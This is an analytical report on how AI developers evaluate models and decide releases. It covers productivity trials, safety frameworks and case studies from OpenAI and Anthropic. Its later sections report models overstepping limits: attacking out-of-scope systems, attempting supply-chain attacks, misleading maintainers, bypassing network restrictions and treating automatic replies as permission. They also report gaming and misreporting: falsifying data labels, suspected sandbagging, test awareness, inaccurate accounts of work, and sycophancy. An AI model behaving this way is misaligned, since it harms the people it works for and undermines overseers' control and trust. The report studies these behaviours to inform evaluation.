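*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 METR trial in which the forecasts came from the participants rather than from a benchmark. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

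The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. In a note on how it communicated the result, METR (2025) considered the programmers' misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown. Release teams may therefore be misled if they take the common shortcut of letting staff try a new model for a few days and asking whether it helps.

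*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original participants now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

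Both estimates are probably too low, according to METR (2026). Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI had probably begun to speed these programmers up, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much.

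A survey that METR (2026) published in May found much larger gains. Respondents said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Value isn't the same as speed, and the respondents weren't the programmers in the trials. METR also doubts that the gains were as large as respondents said, partly because some of the highest claims seemed too high given what those respondents had published. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

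The newest trial compares two models, which is closer to the choice a release team faces. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot covers a single task and METR calls the note unpolished, so it is weak evidence about other work. Repeating this design with more models and tasks could show whether a benchmark's ranking predicts how much each model helps people, which neither the laboratory trial nor the earlier programming trials can do.

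Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that benchmarks miss most of what determines success in practice, because people phrase requests differently, adapt tools to their own purposes and sometimes ignore them. This is part of their case for their own testing programme, and they do not present it as a finding. The two sets of trials are consistent with the claim, but trials are too slow to replace benchmarks before a launch. The laboratory study took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months later, after developers had released stronger models. Trials are more useful for checking which quick tests can be trusted.

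### Agent rankings on new tasks

A ranking that changes whenever the tasks change can't predict much about real use. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) therefore propose ranking AI agents by predictive validity instead of average score. Predictive validity is how well the agents' order on one set of tasks holds on another.

One test comes from a competition with 149 teams, whose agents had to help maintain industrial equipment. The organisers compared some teams' rankings on the public leaderboard with their rankings on hidden tasks. The correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams in the planning part, but −0.13 across 13 teams in the execution part, which suggests that the public ranking had no predictive value for execution.

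With 13 teams, the interval for the second figure runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the public ranking may have been worthless or moderately useful. Patel and colleagues call this result only suggestive. The planning result is firmer, although the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, and these ties make the ranking imprecise. Scores on the hidden tasks averaged 11.3 points lower than the public scores, so the public scores overstated how well the agents would do even where the ranking partly held.

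Patel and colleagues propose three ways to test a ranking. The mildest is to check it on held-back tasks of the same kind. A harder test is to rank agents on several types of equipment and check the order on another type. The hardest is to reword the requests, change the names of machines or add irrelevant details. In one study they cite, the pass rate was 84.1% on tasks about bearings and 42.7% on tasks about motors, and it fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were as vague as a machine operator's might be. However, every agent's score can fall without changing the ranking.

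They also suggest a single score for an agent $c$ that rewards good results and penalises unstable ones:

$$PV(c) = \alpha\,\bar{Y}_c - \beta\,\sigma_c - \gamma\,\mathrm{IQR}_c$$

Here $\bar{Y}_c$ is the agent's average on the original tasks, $\sigma_c$ is how much its rank varies across the three tests, and $\mathrm{IQR}_c$ is the range of the middle half of its task scores. An agent that averages 75 and keeps its rank could score higher than one that averages 80 and drops ten places on unfamiliar equipment. Patel and colleagues haven't settled the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ or the form of the equation. They plan to choose the weights that best predict the ranks on new tasks.

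They acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to confirm their position. They ran no new experiments, all their evidence comes from one industrial field, and much of it consists of unpublished reports on extensions of the same benchmark. They set conditions for withdrawing the claim, including correlations below 0.85 between old and new rankings in at least two of the three tests.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a more favourable view of rankings. Across eight agent benchmarks, it found that rankings change less than absolute scores when evaluators use only some of the tasks. Unrepresentative tasks, faulty graders or the software around the model can distort every score and still leave the order largely intact, as the errors in FrontierMath did. A benchmark is therefore more reliable for a customer choosing between two agents than for a developer deciding whether its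 agent is above a fixed danger threshold.

Even when a ranking holds on hidden tasks, it has only predicted results on another test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise warns that results which carry over to new benchmark-like tasks don't show that the benchmark represents real use. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data connecting their rankings to outcomes in working systems, such as how often operators overrule an agent or how many of its alarms are false. Companies that already run these agents could collect this data from their own records.

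## How developers turn results into a release judgement

Developers rarely have outcome data when a new model is ready, so the leading ones have published policies on which dangerous abilities would require safeguards or a delay. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal policy as a set of if-then rules. If a measure of danger reaches one fixed threshold, a measure of protection must reach another, and the developer stops developing or releasing the model until it does. For example, once a model can guide a novice through most steps of growing a pathogen, its filters might have to block 99% of such requests. Actual policies leave much more to judgement.

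### Three policies without a total score

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tests its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishes the findings. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic separately judges the risk that AI will automate or greatly speed up AI research, and the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developers didn't intend.

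A model that reaches CB-1 can still be released with stronger safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's February 2026 review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, one team at Anthropic runs the tests and another criticises its findings. The results then go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive makes the decision.

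The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The company's leadership decides after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation.

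Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. Each level has an alert threshold set below it as a safety margin. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests won't reach the critical level either.

None of these policies adds up results across areas. A model that could help make a known weapon needs safeguards against that even if it is very bad at hacking. In this respect, the policies resemble floor rules. But assessing dangers one at a time can miss combinations. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives the example of a person misusing a model that also has aims of its own, a case that DeepMind's three categories don't cover.

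### Claude Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model contains these findings:

| Danger | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Treated as reached | The same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1 |
| New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Not reached | None beyond those for CB-1 |
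| AI replaces researchers or doubles the pace of progress | Not reached | None stated |
| Catastrophe through misalignment | Low risk | Assessment unchanged since August |
| Cyberattacks | As good as or better than Mythos 5.1 on every reported test, with no sign of new kinds of attack | A temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks |

Anthropic based its biology findings on a separate set of tests. For Mythos 5.1, these were exercises with human participants, automated tests relevant to CB-1 and others relevant to CB-2. The CB-2 tests included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered virus shells would still package their contents. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on these tests, and it kept several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the earlier model. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 couldn't replace scarce experts.

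The card's summary doesn't name these weaknesses, but Anthropic's assessments of similar models suggest what they are. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and made plans more elaborate than the task required, although it did slightly better than the larger Mythos 5 in virology. In November, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2, like earlier models, cited barely relevant research and overestimated how original its small variations were. These are failures of judgement more than of knowledge, so a test of factual questions about viruses would mostly miss them.

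Results can point in different directions, as they did in one exercise where models saved people a great deal of time on plans that probably wouldn't work. People had 16 hours to work with a model on a scenario about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions would have taken 8.4 working days without Opus 5.5, and 15 days without Mythos 5.2, according to the passages of the Mythos 5.2 card that Mowshowitz quotes. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, even though an expert team had submitted the best one.

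Anthropic treated feasibility as essential and didn't let speed make up for a lack of it. That is reasonable for this threshold, because nobody can carry out a plan that isn't feasible.

### Ruling out a danger by one missing ability

Each minimum safety score that a developer adds makes release harder. But if a model counts as dangerous only when it has every ability on a list, each ability added to the list makes release easier, because lacking any one of them is enough to clear the model. This reasoning fails if someone could do harm without the missing ability or could supply it themselves. For example, an expert with good judgement might discard a model's bad plans and use its good ones.

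DeepMind used the same form of argument in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. To do so, the model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which roughly means understanding what it is and where it is running. DeepMind's tests indicated that the model fell short in at least one of these abilities.

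Six outside reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, mainly questioned whether severe harm requires such stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, which is above the $1 billion at which the reviewers' definition of severe harm starts. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software, sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, which is below that threshold. Nobody hid anything in either case. One good counterexample weakens the claim that severe harm requires stealth, however carefully DeepMind measured stealth.

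The reviewers also studied DeepMind's framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, but couldn't tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only exploratory research. DeepMind may know the answer, but the reviewers had little contact with it. They praised the company for publishing the argument and the tests in more detail than most developers do. Still, readers outside the company can't treat the safety case as evidence of how DeepMind makes release decisions.

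### Mixed results for agents

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards in its products. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless security work and work that has both good and bad uses, but it also refused malicious requests least often. It resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5 on every reported test, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

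Other tests of conduct gave better results. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), the model tried to get round limits on where it could act about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says the model scored better than any earlier model on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. In longer conversations, it handled the topic of biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled surveillance and influence operations worse.

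These results are compatible, because a model can be careful about its own limits and still too willing to help a criminal. Anthropic reported how the model's refusals compared with those of other models, not whether they met a minimum standard, so it is hard to say how much worse they would have had to be to delay the release. Anthropic released the model with a new filter that checks coding agents' actions before they run, and it routed most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. These measures may well make up for the weak refusals, but the agent tests didn't measure this, because Anthropic ran them without the production safeguards.

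Developers don't always act on a score in the dangerous range. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range linked to Anthropic's second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to distrust a high score. But if no high score on this test can count as evidence of danger, Anthropic can use it only to clear models, and needs another test, preferably with real people, to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold.

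### One number as a screen

Lawmakers use a single number at an earlier stage, to decide whose models need close examination. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. California's SB 53, from 2025, sets the threshold at $10^{26}$ and adds further duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Stelling and colleagues note that large developers covered by the Californian law must publish a safety framework, and that breaking it can cost them up to $1 million per violation.

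A common estimate of the training compute of a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just below the European line. The developer can calculate this before training begins. The figure also doesn't depend on a harness, an automatic grader or whether the model recognises a test.

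Training compute is a useful first filter, but it can't establish whether a model is dangerous. A small model trained heavily on virology could fall below a compute threshold and still be a serious risk, and two models trained with the same compute could differ greatly in how often they refuse harmful requests. An index of general ability is a somewhat better filter because it also reflects improvements in training methods, but it has the same limitations.

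Using the index to choose which versions to assess fully can save a lot of staff time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer produces 40 model versions a year, four of which have crossed a danger threshold. A full assessment of one version takes 30 staff-weeks, and running the index on it takes half a staff-week. Assessing every version fully would take 1,200 staff-weeks. If the index selects 12 versions for full assessment, the total is 380. Lowering the cutoff so that it selects 20 raises the total to 620, about half the time needed to assess every version. The developer should choose a low cutoff, because a version selected by mistake takes up 30 staff-weeks, whereas a dangerous version that the index misses gets no further test.

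Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with an earlier one, Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It starts from the finding that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic also checked for new worrying behaviour, so general ability wasn't the only consideration.

Such comparisons become weaker when developers chain them. Opus 5.5 was modestly different from Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 was another modest improvement. Each change can look safe even as the total grows large. Mowshowitz raises this worry about the alignment section of the Mythos 5.2 card, where Anthropic lists what has changed since its previous argument. He accepts that frequent releases probably make this approach necessary, but fears that it will keep old arguments in use too long. A developer can limit the problem by comparing each new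 model with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than the last one it released.

### The dispute over a doubling in speed

In one area, AI research, Anthropic also uses a single number to judge whether a threshold has been crossed. The threshold covers AI that replaces Anthropic's researchers and AI that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic tracks that pace with the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two versions can rank models differently. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the AECI, slightly above Fable 5 at 161, but scored two points below Fable 5 on the public index.

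Anthropic adopted these measures after others had become less useful. Mowshowitz noted in February that Anthropic could no longer rule out the next level of danger with its planned tests of AI research, and relied on a survey of employees instead. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had revised the AI research threshold by August.

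For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI and said external tests were consistent with this. METR ran five tasks over ten working days for that evaluation. It said its work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The tests therefore checked part of Anthropic's evidence, and the company applied the threshold itself.

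In a much deeper investigation published on 5 November, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on the AECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Training compute had not started growing faster, so it didn't explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

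A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card that it didn't believe internal use of the model doubled its overall research progress. Mowshowitz argued that nobody could say this with confidence after METR's report, and that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as reached. He also cited an estimate of 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, in which 32 of 100 refits of the data gave 2 or more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been passed.

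METR's central figures imply that AI has made progress somewhat less than twice as fast. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase of 0.9, then AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times. At the same share, progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for AI alone to double the pace, and 2.25 is well inside METR's interval. Anthropic's statement is therefore defensible as a best guess, but much weaker as a claim to have ruled out a doubling. Whether the policy requires a best guess or requires ruling out a doubling is a question about the burden of proof, and it matters more here than the difference between 1.7 and 2.

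The estimate also depends on the shape assumed for the trend and the models included, choices that readers of an index rarely see. Suppose a score had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose by 30. The score should go back to rising by 15 next year if the extra points were a one-off jump, but should rise by 30 again if the slope has changed and the pace has doubled. Anthropic had previously described its trend as a jump, but wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that a change of slope now fitted better. METR got a higher figure than the speed-up of 1.7 in Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models.

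METR warned that the AECI, which consists of tasks that are easy to verify, may overstate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Further automation of research could also make METR's figure too low. A pace threshold depends on the distances between models' scores, which were the fragile part of Zhu's refitted scale. Polling employees is no substitute for measuring pace from scores. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence about the company's overall pace.

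The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies when the company "observes or expects" enough acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. This is consistent with the system card if the card covered only what Mythos 5.2 did at the time, but someone who read only the card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position on its own policy. An earlier version that METR tested was better at AI research, which leads Mowshowitz to suspect that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay below a doubling. He offers no direct evidence, and versions of a model can differ for many other reasons.

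### What result would have crossed the line?

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2, but he complained that the company hadn't explained what higher result would have changed its mind. He asked the same question about cybersecurity, where scores had also risen. He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition, mostly well. Without a stated cutoff, each new model can do a little better than the last and still be judged below the threshold.

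The biology judgement has no figure comparable to the doubling, so outsiders can't check it in the same way. They could argue about AI research because Anthropic had named a figure and METR had estimated it. But a fixed figure for CB-2 could be badly chosen and trigger safeguards too late, because no one knows which feasibility score corresponds to real danger until someone has developed a new weapon with a model's help. A developer could instead describe in advance a pattern of results that would count, such as a feasible plan from a team without an expert, and explain why if it later decides otherwise.

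### Who can challenge the decision

A judgement that isn't fully written down depends heavily on who can question it. Stelling and colleagues examined this as part of their assessment of 12 developers' frameworks in December 2025. They scored each developer on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions.

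Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, three other companies scored 25%, and the rest evidently scored 0%. Seven of the 12 developers scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which leave the people in charge free to decide whether to take them.

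The assessors scored what companies had written, not what they did, and acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. A company may have a safety team that stops releases despite a weak document, or may ignore a strong one. Some results are also out of date because Anthropic had changed its governance and review rules for risk reports by August 2026.

Outside reviewers can challenge a judgement only if they see the evidence, and they can persuade others only if they may publish it. METR investigated for 11 weeks, with access to unreleased models' scores and interviews with staff. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote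 that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up as well, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy. His concern about competitors is real, but it applies much less to regulators, who could read the full version in confidence.

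## Release decisions where headline scores and other tests disagreed

Enough is public about five recent release decisions, four by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, to compare the model's headline results with its other tests and with what the developer then did. Headline results are those a developer would put first in an announcement, such as benchmark scores or the results of a user trial.

The five cases aren't a fair sample, because they are known only through an update that went wrong, press reports and what the companies chose to publish. They include no developer that quietly shelved a model over one bad test, or that ignored such a test and had no trouble. The developers also chose which results to disclose, and nobody saw how the opposite decision would have turned out.

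### GPT-4o: no test for the fault

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

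The automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Staff who knew how the model was meant to behave also talked to it, and some said it felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Nothing in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance.

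OpenAI launched the update because trial users responded positively, and later said that launching it was the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

More results of the same kind would not have helped, because the update had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial used such ratings to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in that trial whether or not it was good for users. Testing the changes separately didn't reveal the fault either, because each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early view was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

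The staff's unease was the only result that correctly suggested a problem, but it is easy to overrate in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt the same about updates that turned out well. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in ten is bad, and that testers report vague unease about 80% of bad updates and 40% of good ones. Their unease then raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to only 18%. A dedicated test that flagged 80% of bad updates and 5% of good ones would raise it to 64%. Even an 18% chance could have justified a few more days of testing, since delaying a personality change would do little harm.

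OpenAI could undo the mistake quickly because it ran the model on its own machines and the behaviour was common enough to notice within two days. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good.

### GPT-6 Astra: two tests of scope, opposite answers

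OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, advertising scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company built a second set from 20 more recent flaws because it was concerned about contamination, and that Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as Critical based on this and other evidence.

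Astra also did better on the tests of conduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a new suite of alignment evaluations, including one that gave the model an extremely hard security exercise. OpenAI had planted an easier way to get the answer, which was to attack a system outside the assigned target. Sol mounted a serious attack on that system 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the exercise legitimately 1.3% of the time.

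The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied a similar question and got a much worse result. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) also gave models hard security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model could reach, so no real system was at risk. In some runs, Astra tried to insert harmful code into public software that the target relied on, and misled that software's maintainers.

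The table compares the two models' failure rates on six tests. The figures for office work are from the setup users get by default, in which the model has a policy on when to ask for confirmation.

| Failure | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get past a refusal by an automatic reviewer | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
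| Attacks the planted system | OpenAI | 55% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office work | OpenAI | 8% | 3% |
| Tries to deliver harmful code to an outside project | AISI | 6% | 29% |

The mean failure rate falls from 32% to 8.5%, but the rate on the last test rises almost fivefold. Astra may be much better behaved in most of its work, as the mean suggests, but the mean is a poor reason to let it run unattended on security tasks with an internet connection.

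One of several possible causes of the reversal is that OpenAI both trained the model and designed the first five tests. OpenAI says it built several of those tests after training had finished and didn't create training exercises to match the planted-system test, but its idea of what misconduct looks like may still have shaped both the training and the tests. AISI instead took its scenario from recent incidents, including one of its own.

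Some of the gap between 6% and 29% may also reflect skill. AISI's figure counts only runs in which the model tried to deliver the code, and many runs stalled before that, often while the model was trying to open an account. A less able model with the same tendencies would have a lower rate. This makes the result a less clear measure of Astra's tendencies, but hardly more reassuring for a release team, because the harm depends on both what a model will try and what it can carry out.

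If Astra recognised that it was being tested, this could have distorted the two results in opposite directions. It may have left OpenAI's planted system alone because it suspected a trap, and may have attacked in AISI's exercises because it realised that nothing was real. Souly and colleagues think this realisation may explain some of the attacks but still find the behaviour concerning. OpenAI's card also includes a caution from AISI that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers acted outside their scope after wrongly stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

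### Three sets of figures for one test

Published figures for the AISI test differ because they come from different stages of testing and different sets of scenarios. In the early results on OpenAI's card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they were more explicit. AISI's own report gives 29%. It also reports that explicit instructions reduced the behaviour from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, but only in the ten scenarios that had most often produced it in early testing, so the 4 of 49 can't be compared with the 2 of 500.

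Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, which match the report after rounding. The headline is misleading if readers connect it with those rates, because the instructions in these runs listed what was in scope but didn't say that everything else was out of scope.

AISI made the simulation more realistic between the early and final results. If Astra attacked only when it recognized a simulation, this change should have lowered the attack rate, but the published rate was higher. This is weak evidence against that reassuring explanation, because AISI also allowed longer runs than usual, which gave the model more time to finish an attack.

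The details of the test are more useful than the rate, because customers can learn two precautions from them that they couldn't have learned from an average of conduct scores. Adding one sentence, which said that anything not listed was out of scope, prevented most of the attacks in the ten worst scenarios. In the same scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, received only an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and treated that as permission in 44%. Sol never asked. Customers can therefore state the limits explicitly and make sure that automatic replies can't be mistaken for approval.

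### A low rate that proves little

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 50.6% of samples across Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

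A release team that entered 0.17% in a table next to Sol's 36% would be reporting a precise figure from findings that Apollo considered inconclusive.

OpenAI also found that monitors could learn less from Astra's written reasoning than from earlier models'. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and Sol, using the simulation method that Williams and colleagues had applied to ChatGPT. Its automatic monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The monitor judged misconduct by reading the model's reasoning, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the drop in flags may reflect poorer detection instead of better conduct. Even so, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

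Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said publicly that he was very worried that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review, argues that developers can't use counts from mundane tasks to support broad claims about a model's alignment.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, but initially gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities. It also added a monitor that checked for unauthorised actions whenever the model used tools. OpenAI argued that the model's own alignment is the main protection and monitoring is a second layer. AISI had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks for its test, and thinks the filters would probably have stopped much of what it saw, so its result doesn't show that the release was a mistake.

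OpenAI had AISI's early figures when it published the card, but the card gives them only for Astra. On 9 September, OpenAI amended the card to stress that a test without failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. Readers didn't learn that Astra had done worse than Sol until AISI published its own post, which it dates 28 September, 25 days after the launch.

All these results come from tests, so they can't show which tester better predicted how Astra behaves with customers. The monitor that OpenAI deployed could count violations in customer use, at least those it can detect.

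### GPT-6.1 Astra: more able and held back

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished, but worse at staying within the limits that users set.

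According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes went ahead without asking for permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication.

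None of these reports gives the model's score on any general index. The claim that a headline score would have favoured release is therefore inferred from the statement that the model was better at complex tasks. This is a reasonable inference because several tests in the current indexes reward a model for finishing long tasks, and few penalise it for overstepping its instructions.

Laziness and overstepping may both depend on how persistent an agent is. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but it will also bypass more deliberate restrictions. If so, a benchmark that counts only finished tasks rewards some of the behaviour that a test of scope penalises. Jain said the right balance remains hard to find.

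The decision fits OpenAI's promise after GPT-4o to block launches over deception and other behavioral problems even when other measures look good. But the tests may not have been its only reason. Three days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent in training had bypassed its network restrictions, and the company had paused much of its work with its most capable models. The agent wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint, but a company under that much scrutiny might still withhold a model it would otherwise have released.

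Because GPT-6.1 Astra was withheld, nobody knows how much harm it would have done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would look for the root cause of the deception, keep the same underlying model for later versions and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

### GPT-6.2 Astra: a smaller decline and a release

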